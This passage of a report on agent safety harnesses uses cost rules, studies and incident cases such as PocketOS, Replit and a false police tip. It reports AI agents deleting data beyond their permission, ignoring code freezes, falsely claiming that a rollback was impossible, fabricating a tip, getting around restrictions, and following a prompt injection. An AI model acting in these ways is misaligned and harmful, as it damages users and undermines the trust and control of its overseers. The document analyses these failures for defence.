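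Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with two periods. Let B₀ be the later benefit of leaving the land alone and B₁ the later benefit of developing it. Both depend on facts that the planner will learn only at the start of the second period. The value of keeping the option open is

option value = E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

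where E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first term describes a planner who learns the facts and then picks the better choice. The second describes one who has to pick by the averages. Option value is never negative, because a planner who learns more can still make the choice that looked best before. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so it applies even to a company that cares only about its average result.

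The same calculation works for an agent about to delete an old database. Suppose deletion saves $200 a year in storage, but there is a 1% chance that a customer still needs the data and the company will lose $10,000. Deleting it now is worth $98 on average (0.99 × $200 − 0.01 × $10,000), so a simple comparison of averages favors deletion. If the agent can find out tomorrow whether anyone needs the data, it can wait and delete the database only if nobody does. Waiting is then worth $198 on average (0.99 × $200), before subtracting about 55 cents for the extra day of storage. The option value is the difference, $100.

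That $100 is also p × L, the expected loss that a perfect check would prevent. In the cost rule, q discounts p × L to account for checks that sometimes fail.

Fisher stresses that waiting has value only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. A cancel window is therefore worthless if nobody looks at the pending action before the window closes.

Delay can also cause a permanent loss. The OECD, in its account of option value, points out that benefits as well as costs can be irreversible. A cheap flight may sell out while an agent waits for approval. If an attacker is copying customer records at a cost to the company of $1,000 a minute, waiting five minutes for permission to cut off access costs $5,000, far more than the $90 that the check in the example would avert.

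Expected losses from delay belong on the cost side of the rule, along with c. In an emergency, an agent can often take a reversible step at once, such as suspending an account, and leave the deletion for later review. The user can also approve some urgent actions in advance. Anthropic's constitution describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It tells Claude to avoid actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, but it also lists checking in more than necessary on simple tasks as a fault.

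### When the agent needs a result to continue

Staging is harder when the agent's next step depends on the result of the action it has put on hold. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, note that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not a development went ahead. If a planner can learn only by building, waiting brings no information. An agent is in the same position if it can't find out whether a server setting works without changing it.

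One option is to run the action on a copy. *LEAP* (2026) describes a system in which a draft model proposes several steps ahead and tries each in a copy of the environment, so each proposal can use the result of the one before. A second model then generates its own actions, and the system commits the draft model's proposals up to the first one that doesn't match. *TomasuLLM* (2026) also runs predicted steps in isolated copies, and commits them in order after checking what they relied on against the committed state.

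Both systems use copies to save time. Their validation checks only whether the main model would have taken the same step, so a mistaken deletion by that model would pass. But they show that an agent can see an action's result before the action becomes final, and a person or an automatic checker could review it at that point.

A copy can't show whether a bank will approve a transfer or how a stranger will reply to an email. The agent has to act to find out, but it can often begin with less at stake, for example by sending one message before sending a thousand. The cost rule then applies first to the small trial and separately to the rest.

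### Where to place checks in a long task

The cost rule covers one action at a time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) address how to schedule checks across a whole task. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. When the final result looked wrong, people usually went through the steps from the beginning, found the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest.

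Their model chooses checkpoints that minimize the expected time for this work. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = confirmation time + P(no error) × V(j) + Σₘ P(first error at m) × [time to inspect steps i + 1 to m + time to correct step m + time to redo steps m to j + V(m − 1)]

V(j) is the shortest expected time from a confirmed step j to the end. The sum covers every step m where the first error could occur. If each step is correct with probability a, the chance of no error is aʲ⁻ⁱ, and the chance that the first error occurs at m is aᵐ⁻ⁱ⁻¹ × (1 − a). A program works backward from the end of the task to find the best next checkpoint for each step.

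Zhou and colleagues tested these schedules on 48 people who supervised a simulated agent in an online shop, an image editor and a cooking game. Each person did each type of task once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 participants (81%) preferred them. They reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

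The time comparison used only runs that contained an error. At the accuracy rates Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would have no errors, and the extra checks would only make those runs slower. The average saving in real use would be smaller, and smaller still with a more reliable agent. In a simulated 16-step task, the model placed a check after almost every step when accuracy was 70% or lower, but only at the end when accuracy was 99%.

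That schedule would be dangerous for an agent that can make payments. If step 9 of the 16 is a $100,000 transfer with a 1% chance of being wrong, a check at the end comes too late to stop it. By the cost rule, a check just before the transfer would avert an expected loss of $900 at q = 0.9. The model excludes this loss because it measures only time and assumes the agent can redo any step. Zhou and colleagues leave financial loss, irreversible errors and mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions to future work. Until then, a sensible approach is to require a check before each irreversible step and use their schedule for the others.

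### Approvals that go out of date

An action may wait minutes or hours for approval, and the facts behind the decision can change in the meantime. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 credits of its daily limit of 10. Two agents each request a transfer of 1 credit. Each request is within the limit when the system checks it, but if both go through, the team will have spent 11.

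The system can recheck the budget at commit or reserve the credit when the request enters review. Peng and Wu compared these methods in a test with one transfer awaiting approval, another competing for the same budget, and 16 unrelated transfers.

| Method | Unrelated transfers completed during the wait | Could the approved transfer still go through? |
|---|---|---|
| Lock everything until the decision | 0 of 16 | Yes |
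| Recheck the budget at commit | 16 of 16 | No, the competitor had used the budget |
| Reserve the credit | 16 of 16 | Yes |

Rechecking prevents overspending but can waste the reviewer's work. Reservation avoids that waste, but only if the system that holds the budget supports it. Peng and Wu note that many outside services can't take part in such a scheme, and they did not test it with any outside service.

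The same thing can happen to files. In a live test reported in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026), one agent session read a file and queued an edit for approval. Another session then saved a newer version. When the approval came through, the harness rechecked the permissions but not the file's version, and the old edit overwrote the newer work. This was a single run, but it shows that a valid permission doesn't make an old edit safe. The harness also has to compare versions as part of the write itself, or another change can occur between the check and the write.

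Rechecking can also be too strict. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans to put a saved copy of some data into service. An audit note and a failed validation both change the copy's version number, but only the failed validation makes the plan unsafe. Checking the version number would stop the agent in both cases, while checking whether the data is still valid would stop it only when necessary, provided the designer has thought of every condition that matters.

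A system can also give approvals an expiry time. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, simulated five systems that adjust themselves, including a sensor network and a job scheduler. Without any attacker, 3.4% to 24.7% of correct approvals had become wrong eight simulation steps later. They set the expiry time by dividing the distance to a safety limit by the recent rate of change. For example, if a network may lose up to 10% of its data packets, currently loses 4%, and its loss rate has been changing by about one percentage point per step, an approval lasts six steps. This reduced the share of outdated approvals to between 0 and 1.8%, although some of the reduction may have come from letting fewer actions through. The method needs a measurable limit, such as a budget, so it can't be used to check the wording of an email.

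### Harmless steps that add up

A check on each action can also fail because no single action is wrong. In Hossain and colleagues' main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A prompt injection in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse. *Cordon* (2026) defines such cases as side effects for which the decision to commit depends on evidence from several earlier events.

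Reading the prompt more carefully would not raise q here, because the evidence is not in the prompt. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files the agent used to create each new file. In the example, it links `report.csv` to the raw invoices, and the system can show this link to the reviewer or block the email. When the monitor blocked actions by itself, it cut the share of runs with unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. It can raise false alarms, because it treats a new file as derived from every file used to create it, even if the agent copied nothing sensitive.

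Small payments pose a similar problem. Suppose an agent makes 200 purchases of $50 based on one instruction, and there is a 0.001 probability that it misunderstood the instruction. Under the cost rule, no single purchase justifies a 50-cent check, and checking all of them would cost $100. But the purchases total $10,000, so one 50-cent check of the whole order would avert an expected loss of $9 at q = 0.9. To make that check possible, the harness has to hold the purchases and commit them together, or keep a running total and request a check when the total reaches a limit.

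## Case reports of deleted data, unintended web submissions and mistaken transfers

Case reports can show how a mistake reached the point of commit, which checks were in place and whether anyone could repair the damage. They rarely contain the probabilities needed for the cost rule. Most reports come from the person who suffered the loss or from a company whose product was involved, and both have an interest in who is blamed.

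### PocketOS: one request and nine seconds

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for rental businesses. Its customers, mainly car rental firms, relied on this live database to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. PocketOS stored its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model.

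The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. On Friday, April 24, the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing that is unrelated to staged execution. It encountered a credential mismatch, a problem with login details. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the virtual disk that holds a service's data.

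The agent needed an API token, which identifies a program to Railway much as a password identifies a person. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave access to everything else in the company's Railway account. The agent sent the token in a single web request with the command `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. Railway's server ran the command without a confirmation step or a delay, so the deletion took effect as soon as the server accepted the request. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

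The agent may have believed it was deleting test data. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked whether other environments shared the volume. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can produce a plausible account of a mistake whether or not the account is accurate. The agent also listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive Git commands unless the user asks for them. According to Crane, these rules match Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own, so written rules against destructive actions were in place and did not prevent the deletion.

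The backups seemed to be gone too. Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself and, according to its documentation, wiping the volume deleted them. PocketOS restored the newest backup it could recover, which was three months old and lacked all reservations and customer accounts created since then. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct the bookings from Stripe payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of his newer customers had no account in the restored database, although Stripe was still billing them.

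Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes of the deletion. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway recovered it on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes Crane saying that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes once Cooper found out, and Cooper confirmed the time. Tom's Hardware reported that the data was restored "apparently in full". The lasting harm was therefore the interruption and the manual work, rather than the loss of three months of records.

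### What Railway's account adds

Mahmoud Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, gives the company's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He writes that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in Railway's customer dashboard. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up their own. Neither he nor Cooper makes clear which copy Railway used for PocketOS.

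Crane also writes that every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab replies that customers can limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, though he concedes that this choice was not obvious when creating a token. A narrower token would have helped only if it excluded the production volume. But managing a live service's domains probably requires access to production, and none of the limits Abdelwahab lists restricts a token to particular operations, such as changing domains.

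Nobody disputes that the delay was missing. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The dashboard could also collect changes, including the removal of a database, and show them for review before any took effect. A program that sent `volumeDelete` directly to the server bypassed both forms of staging. Railway had designed this route for scripts, whose authors decide in advance what they will do, but an agent decides what to do as it runs.

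Railway (2026) extended the 48-hour delay to these direct requests within a week. Abdelwahab adds that backup deletions are now delayed too. With the delay, Crane could have canceled the PocketOS deletion, because the mistake was obvious and he raised the alarm within minutes. In exchange, each volume that a customer did want to delete would have stayed in storage for two more days.

A confirmation prompt would have been less reliable. The request identified the volume only by a code beginning with `3d2c42fb`, so anyone who saw the raw command would have had to know or look up what the volume contained. Crane wants hosts to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, such as having a person type the volume's name or approve the deletion by text message. That would give the reviewer more information, provided the name shows what the volume is for.

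Railway also offers agents a safer route, an MCP server with a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach. Abdelwahab writes that an agent can't "go rogue" there. Even if that is true, the PocketOS agent didn't use that route, but sent its request straight to Railway's server with a token it found on the user's machine. A safe route protects data only if the unsafe one is closed or has the same delay, so the change to `volumeDelete` matters more than the new tools.

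Crane blames the two companies more than the model. He calls instructions in a system prompt "advisory, not enforcing" and argues that the host's systems have to enforce the limits. Cooper, quoted by Leib, called the agent a "rogue customer AI" that had received a token with full permissions. Crane had a financial interest in the question and had already contacted lawyers, and Railway had a reputation to protect. However, Railway's response largely supports Crane's argument about the design, because the company changed its server rather than asking customers to write better prompts.

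### The same command eleven days earlier

Another Railway customer had lost a volume this way before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, the customer asked for help with a volume deleted on April 13 and said that any copy from before the deletion would do, even a snapshot from Railway's own infrastructure. A Railway employee replied that `volumeDelete` removes a volume immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

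Railway thus told one customer that the command's deletion was permanent, and less than two weeks later recovered data that another customer had lost to the same command. The two cases may have differed technically, but if Railway kept disaster backups for every customer, as Abdelwahab writes, it may also have had a copy of the first customer's volume. Crane had the chief executive's personal help, and his post had more than 6.8 million views by the time Leib wrote about it, though this does not prove that Railway recovered his data because of the publicity.

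In Waghmare and Sufi's classes, both deletions were R3 at best, because only the host could reverse them. Whether such a deletion is permanent depends partly on what the host can and will do, which the user may not learn until afterward. A harness has to decide in advance whether to stop an agent, so it can't rely on the host to restore the data.

### Deletions that reached the wrong files

The PocketOS agent apparently misjudged what a volume ID referred to, and agents make similar mistakes with file and folder names. In September 2026, Claude Code deleted about 48,000 files from a real project in 103 seconds, although the user had told it to modify only a test copy. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, traces the mistake to a directory junction, a Windows entry that looks like a folder but leads to a folder somewhere else. Files that appear to be inside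 a test copy can therefore be the originals, and emptying the copy can delete them.

Each file's deletion was a separate commit, and the agent made about 470 per second on average, too fast for anyone watching to stop it. A person or automatic checker reading the command beforehand might not have objected either, because the path was inside the test copy, where the user had allowed changes. A preview would have exposed the mistake only if it followed the junction and listed each file's real location.

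Staging the changes themselves suits this problem better. With a staging file system such as Zhong and colleagues' YoloFS, the harness doesn't have to infer from the command which files it will delete. The user would see 48,000 pending deletions in the real project. Putting the test copy on a separate machine, with no link to the original, would also have prevented the loss.

OpenAI found a related mistake in Codex. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who had looked into "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Most often, the model had tried to create a temporary folder by changing `$HOME`, the setting that tells programs where the user's personal folder is, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. A command to delete `$HOME` can remove a temporary folder or the user's personal files, depending on the setting's value when the command runs,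 so a checker needs that value as well as the command.

These deletions mostly happened when users had given Codex full access without automatic review or a sandbox, which confines an agent's commands to part of the machine. Existing protections might therefore have prevented many of them. Sottiaux's explanation does not make clear why those users were working without protection, but safeguards that people can leave off will not protect everyone.

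Adversa AI, a security company, describes a case in which a user asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to reorganize a folder. The agent failed to create a new folder but treated the attempt as a success and moved the files to a destination that did not exist. On Windows, a move of this kind can rename a file instead, and the next file moved may then overwrite it.

A confirmation prompt for each move would have shown only an ordinary file name and a plausible destination. A more useful check would be for the harness to confirm that the new folder exists before it lets the agent move anything. Copying the files first and deleting the originals only after comparing the two sets would also have worked, though it would have used some extra disk space.

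### A professor's notes and a family's photographs

On November 4, 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. Cross reports that Claude deleted his entire fall syllabus and a year of constitutional law lecture notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes Claude's apology: "I deleted your files through my own carelessness."

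Baude recovered the files from the version history kept by Dropbox, an online storage service. Without that history, the online copy might not have helped, because a service that syncs folders across devices normally syncs deletions too. According to Cross, the files survived only because Claude couldn't reach the history.

A preview of the files to be deleted would probably have prevented this loss. Renumbering pages means editing documents, so the list should have been empty. Baude could have seen that something was wrong when his syllabus appeared on it, without understanding shell commands. A harness could apply the same test automatically by holding every deletion in a task that calls only for edits.

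In early 2026, Nick Davidov, the founder of a venture capital firm, used Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, to organize his wife's desktop. Docker, which makes software for isolating programs, reports that he gave the agent permission to delete only temporary Office files. The agent instead deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs, between 15,000 and 27,000 files. Davidov recovered them from Apple's iCloud, which keeps deleted files for 30 days.

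The agent had used shell commands that bypassed the Trash, just as the PocketOS agent bypassed the dashboard's 48-hour delay. The Trash is a form of staged deletion, because files that people delete with a mouse stay there until someone empties it. In both cases, the designers had protected only the interface that people normally use. A harness could move files to the Trash whenever the agent issues a delete command, though it would have to catch every command and script that can delete a file.

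### Replit: a code freeze that existed only in words

In the most widely discussed early case, in July 2025, software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, which offers programming tools online. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, and had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. But the agent deleted the records of more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies from the live database. According to Adversa AI, it also created a database of 4,000 fictional people.

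When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that it had destroyed every version of the database and that rolling back to an earlier version was impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Had he believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. An agent's statement that a loss is permanent is no more reliable than its statement that a task went well, and a user should check the backups before accepting either.

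Lemkin's request for approval was a confirmation rule, but nothing outside the model enforced it. The agent still had permission to change the live database, so the deletion took effect as soon as the database ran the command. Removing that permission during the freeze would have prevented the deletion, however the agent interpreted the instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized publicly. Adversa AI reports that the company soon began testing separate databases for development and production, which lets an agent experiment on data that no customer depends on.

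Crane points to a similar failure in Cursor's Plan Mode, which is supposed to limit the agent to reading until the user approves its plan. In December 2025, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a "critical bug" in how the mode enforced its limits, after an agent had deleted files and shut down running programs. According to Crane, the user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. Plan Mode is a form of staged execution, but it protects users only if the software blocks restricted actions until they approve the plan.

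### Real websites used in tests

A browser agent can commit an action with one click on "submit", and the result usually goes to someone else's computer. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior by Claude that the company found in its own work: submitting a sensitive form on a real website, running commands on a server through a software flaw, reaching restricted data, and getting around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies.

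The best documented case took place on July 18, 2026. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model filled out the site's tip form and suggested it might have information about one of the murders.

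The model made up the tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), it claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page did not describe the perpetrator. The instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. The model therefore had to judge for itself whether a made-up tip counted as destructive.

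The action took effect when the model submitted the form, and Anthropic could not take the tip back. It did little damage because the website's records marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic had no control over the check on the receiving side that caught the mistake. If the tip had reached a detective, retracting it later would not have recovered the time spent on it.

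CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on October 7. That was 81 days after the submission. Bot Mutiny puts the delay in detecting and reporting it at two months, and the police called the delay "unacceptable". A 48-hour cancel window like Railway's would not have helped, because nobody at Anthropic knew there was anything to cancel. Crane, by contrast, learned of his loss almost immediately because his product stopped working.

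For an automated test on random pages, a better form of staging would hold back every submission and let the model do everything else. The harness could record what the model was about to send without sending it, or run the test on saved copies of the pages. A list of forbidden actions allows everything else by default, including anything its author forgot to list. Asking a person to approve each submission would be slower, and in a large test it would bring back approval fatigue.

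Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, reports a second incident, in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August 2026 after practice environments failed to load. Fortune may be describing the same case when it reports, without naming the website, that a model submitted government forms instead of stopping before the last step. The practice environments were meant to keep the agents' actions away from the real site, but the agents could still reach it. A safer harness would have blocked the real site throughout the test and ended the run if the practice version failed to load.

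Anthropic calls most of the behaviors in its report "persistence," meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task as given. The visa forms and the PocketOS agent's search for a token seem to fit this description, but the police tip doesn't, because nothing was blocking the model. Anthropic said in the report that it was changing its training to make such behavior less likely. Training a model to stop at obstacles could prevent more incidents like the visa forms, but it would not fix a gap in the instructions like the one that allowed the police tip.

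Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Bot Mutiny adds that access will stay off until Anthropic confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such actions. This prevents further submissions from those tests but makes the tests less like real use. It doesn't help customers who want an agent to complete real forms. For them, the check before the final click has to show what the agent is about to send and to whom.

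Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact", but it was assessing its own models, and it withheld the organizations' names and some details, partly at the organizations' request. The police did not treat the matter as minor. According to Cross, the White House's AI task force responded by demanding that companies disclose unauthorized agent behavior immediately.

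### Lobstar Wilde: a gift a thousand times too large

A cryptocurrency transfer is harder to undo than most deletions, because no bank or host can reverse it once the network has confirmed it. In February 2026, Lobstar Wilde, an agent that traded cryptocurrency and posted on X, sent about 52.4 million LOBSTAR tokens to a stranger. The stranger had asked for 4 SOL, another cryptocurrency, to treat an uncle's tetanus infection. That amount was then worth roughly $300. The intended transfer seems to have been about 52,000 LOBSTAR tokens.

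Many observers suspected an error in units. The transfer was about 1,000 times the amount apparently intended, which is consistent with a decimal point misplaced by three places. Nik Pash, who built the agent, blamed lost memory instead. He said the agent had restarted after a crash without its record of what the wallet held, then gave away the whole balance as if it were a small sum. An error in units better explains the factor of 1,000, but only if the intended number really was 52,000. Observers may have calculated that number from the transfer itself.

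The size of the loss is also uncertain. Published estimates of the tokens' market value ranged from about $250,000 to about $440,000, but the recipient reportedly sold them for about $40,000. Few people were buying the token, so a large sale pushed down its price. In the cost rule, L is what the owner could have obtained for the tokens, which was probably much closer to $40,000 than to the market value.

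Staging could have caught the mistake under either explanation. A preview that showed the amount in dollars and as a share of the wallet would have revealed that a gift intended to be about $300 was about to empty it. A limit on each transfer, or a wallet that held only as much as the agent was allowed to lose, would have worked without a reviewer. A confirmation prompt that showed only the number of tokens would have been weaker, because a reviewer would have needed to know the token's price to see that 52,400,000 was wrong.

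### Mechanisms without rates

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen. The PocketOS deletion shows that one request could bypass a 48-hour delay, but not how often agents delete databases. Estimating that would require the number of times agents had the chance to do so, which none of these reports contains. Sottiaux's "handful of reports" could reflect a rare bug among a very large number of Codex sessions or a common one that few people reported. The 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues studied can't supply the number of opportunities either.

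The selection of published cases is also uneven. A founder's post that reaches millions of readers is more likely to be recorded than a customer's forum thread about the same problem. Near misses are reported even less often because a user who rejects a bad command has little reason to write about it, so cases in which a check worked are probably underrepresented. Comparing the published failures of different products would mostly measure how many people use and discuss them.

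Early reports can also be wrong about the damage. The OECD's AI incident database entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) includes an AI-generated summary that describes the deletion of all backups and "significant data loss". The entry is dated April 27, the day after Crane announced the recovery. Counts of permanent losses based on early reports will therefore be too high.

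Lemkin, Baude, Davidov and Crane all recovered data that had seemed lost, because a copy survived where the agent could not delete it. These recoveries support keeping such copies, but they depended on circumstances that the users had not necessarily planned. Davidov had 30 days before iCloud removed the photographs for good, and Crane needed his host's cooperation. An agent with access to the Dropbox history or the offsite backups might have deleted those too. No backup could have helped with the false tip or the LOBSTAR tokens, because the police had already received the message and the stranger the money.

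## What collected incidents and usage records show

Researchers have collected many incident reports to find out which mistakes are common, and companies have counted what agents do in ordinary use. Public reports of harm rarely describe the uneventful sessions around it. Usage records include those sessions but contain little about harm that nobody noticed.

### 290 reports of damaged, deleted and leaked files

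Before building the YoloFS file system, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. They left out duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 205 came from GitHub and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government list of software vulnerabilities. Claude Code accounted for 97 reports and Codex for 61.

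They sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits (attacks shown to work) and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. To settle the definitions, they labeled 100 reports by hand. An AI agent then labeled all 290, and they reviewed its work. The table covers the 207 incidents and exploits. Each row leaves out reports that lacked the relevant information, and rounding affects some totals.

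| Question | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Overwrote or altered files 44%, deleted files 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, apologized 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, only in part 17%, not at all 23% |

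Since overwriting was more common than deletion, a harness that asks for confirmation only before deletions would miss the largest group of cases. In a typical overwriting case, the agent replaced working code with a placeholder or emptied a file. Staging changes until commit can hold back both overwriting and deletion, which together make up 83% of the cases. It is less useful against leaks, because a secret is exposed as soon as it leaves the machine.

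In the 40% of cases with a permanent loss, users often had no saved copy of what they lost, such as personal files without a backup or work not yet committed in Git. An agent that carries on after erasing a file will not warn anyone, so a harness that relies on the agent to report trouble would have missed most of these cases.

### Causes in the model, the harness and the user

Zhong and colleagues looked for causes in all 290 reports and often found more than one in a single report. The harness contributed to 218, the model to 168 and the user's review to 105.

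The model's most common failure, in 130 reports, was an action that did not match what the user wanted. One agent was allowed to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code. In 56 reports, the model did not follow an explicit instruction. In 28 of those, the harness had condensed a long session and dropped the instruction from the text the model was working from, so a more obedient model would not have helped. Prompt injection contributed to only 21 reports.

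Existing harness protections failed in 147 reports. Many harnesses decide whether to allow a shell command by comparing its wording with a list of patterns. A command's wording does not determine its effect, so these filters can block harmless commands and allow harmful ones. In 130 reports, the harness had fixed rules that were too loose for the task or so strict that users got around them. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

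In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the user saw a prompt that did not make clear what the command would do.

These counts are useful as a guide to where a designer could have intervened, but they do not show that harnesses are more to blame than models. Almost any harmful action can count as a harness failure, since a stricter harness would have stopped it, and the 83 weaknesses include flaws that had not harmed anyone.

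### How many tool calls are irreversible

None of these reports gives the number of actions that went well. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer, with a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's API. For each call, Anthropic's model Claude read the system prompt and the conversation so far, then judged what kind of work it was, whether a person was involved and whether the action was reversible. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's staff could not inspect the calls, but they checked Claude's judgments against internal data where they could.

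Claude classified 0.8% of the calls as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Nearly half of all calls were for software engineering, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. The 73% is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, and involvement doesn't necessarily mean that a person approved the call. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest ones (87%), although complex tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong.

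The 0.8% depends on what counts as irreversible. Zhai and colleagues, for instance, would class the email to a customer as compensable. Some of the calls probably came from tests in which nothing real happened. The sample also gives extra weight to tasks with many calls, such as coding with repeated file edits, so an agent that answers customers' emails could have a much higher share of irreversible calls. An irreversible call isn't necessarily a mistake, since users presumably wanted to send most emails to customers.

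Even a small share adds up over a long task. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the probability of at least one in 100 calls would be

1 − (1 − 0.008)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

or about 55%. But the calls are unlikely to be independent. An agent that sends appointment reminders makes irreversible calls all day, while one that edits code in a test copy may never make any. Suppose that in one run out of ten, 8% of the calls are irreversible, and that the other nine runs have none. The average is still 0.8%, but only about 10% of 100-call runs would include an irreversible call. At the other extreme, if no run ever had more than one, 80% of runs would include one. Anthropic could not link calls from the same run, so its data cannot settle which is closer to the truth.

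Staging only the irreversible calls would greatly reduce the cost of review because they are such a small share of the total. In 1,000 calls, about eight would need checking, which would cost $4 at 50 cents each, compared with $500 for checking every call. The difficulty is identifying the irreversible calls correctly. If the harness mistook 5% of the reversible calls for irreversible ones, the reviewer would also get about 50 needless prompts.

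### Lasting damage in ordinary coding sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines whole sessions instead of single calls, using 20,574 logs that developers made public between September 2024 and April 2026. GPT-5.4 searched the logs for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. A second pass discarded almost half of the episodes because the conversation did not support them, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of those and judged 93% to be genuine.

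In 90.5% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust in the agent. In 8.4%, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes (0.07%) involved damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those, the agent had overstepped an explicit limit on its authority, for example by finalizing a software release without confirmation, or by rewriting a project's Git history and deleting uncommitted work.

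Eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions is about one per 1,870 sessions. Under the cost rule, a check that cost 50 cents per session and caught 90% of such errors would pay for itself only if the average loss exceeded about $1,040. A check that ran only before releases and changes to Git history would be easier to justify because it would run less often.

The figure of 11 is uncertain, however, because GPT-5.4's severity labels matched the experts' in only 64 of 100 sampled episodes. The true number could be several times higher or lower. Tang and colleagues also could not see damage that a developer discovered after the session or repaired without mentioning it.

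Their data give another reason to doubt that errors are independent. When one session contained an episode of this kind, the next session in the same project also did 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% otherwise. Problems therefore cluster in certain projects. At a given average error rate, this means fewer projects have problems than if errors were independent, but the affected projects have more of them.

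### How often users turn the checks off

Many users turn off confirmation prompts and so lose their protection. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in mid-2026, before auto mode became the default, started with permission checks off. By then, 62% of users had at some point either used that setting or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that approved some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any command run.

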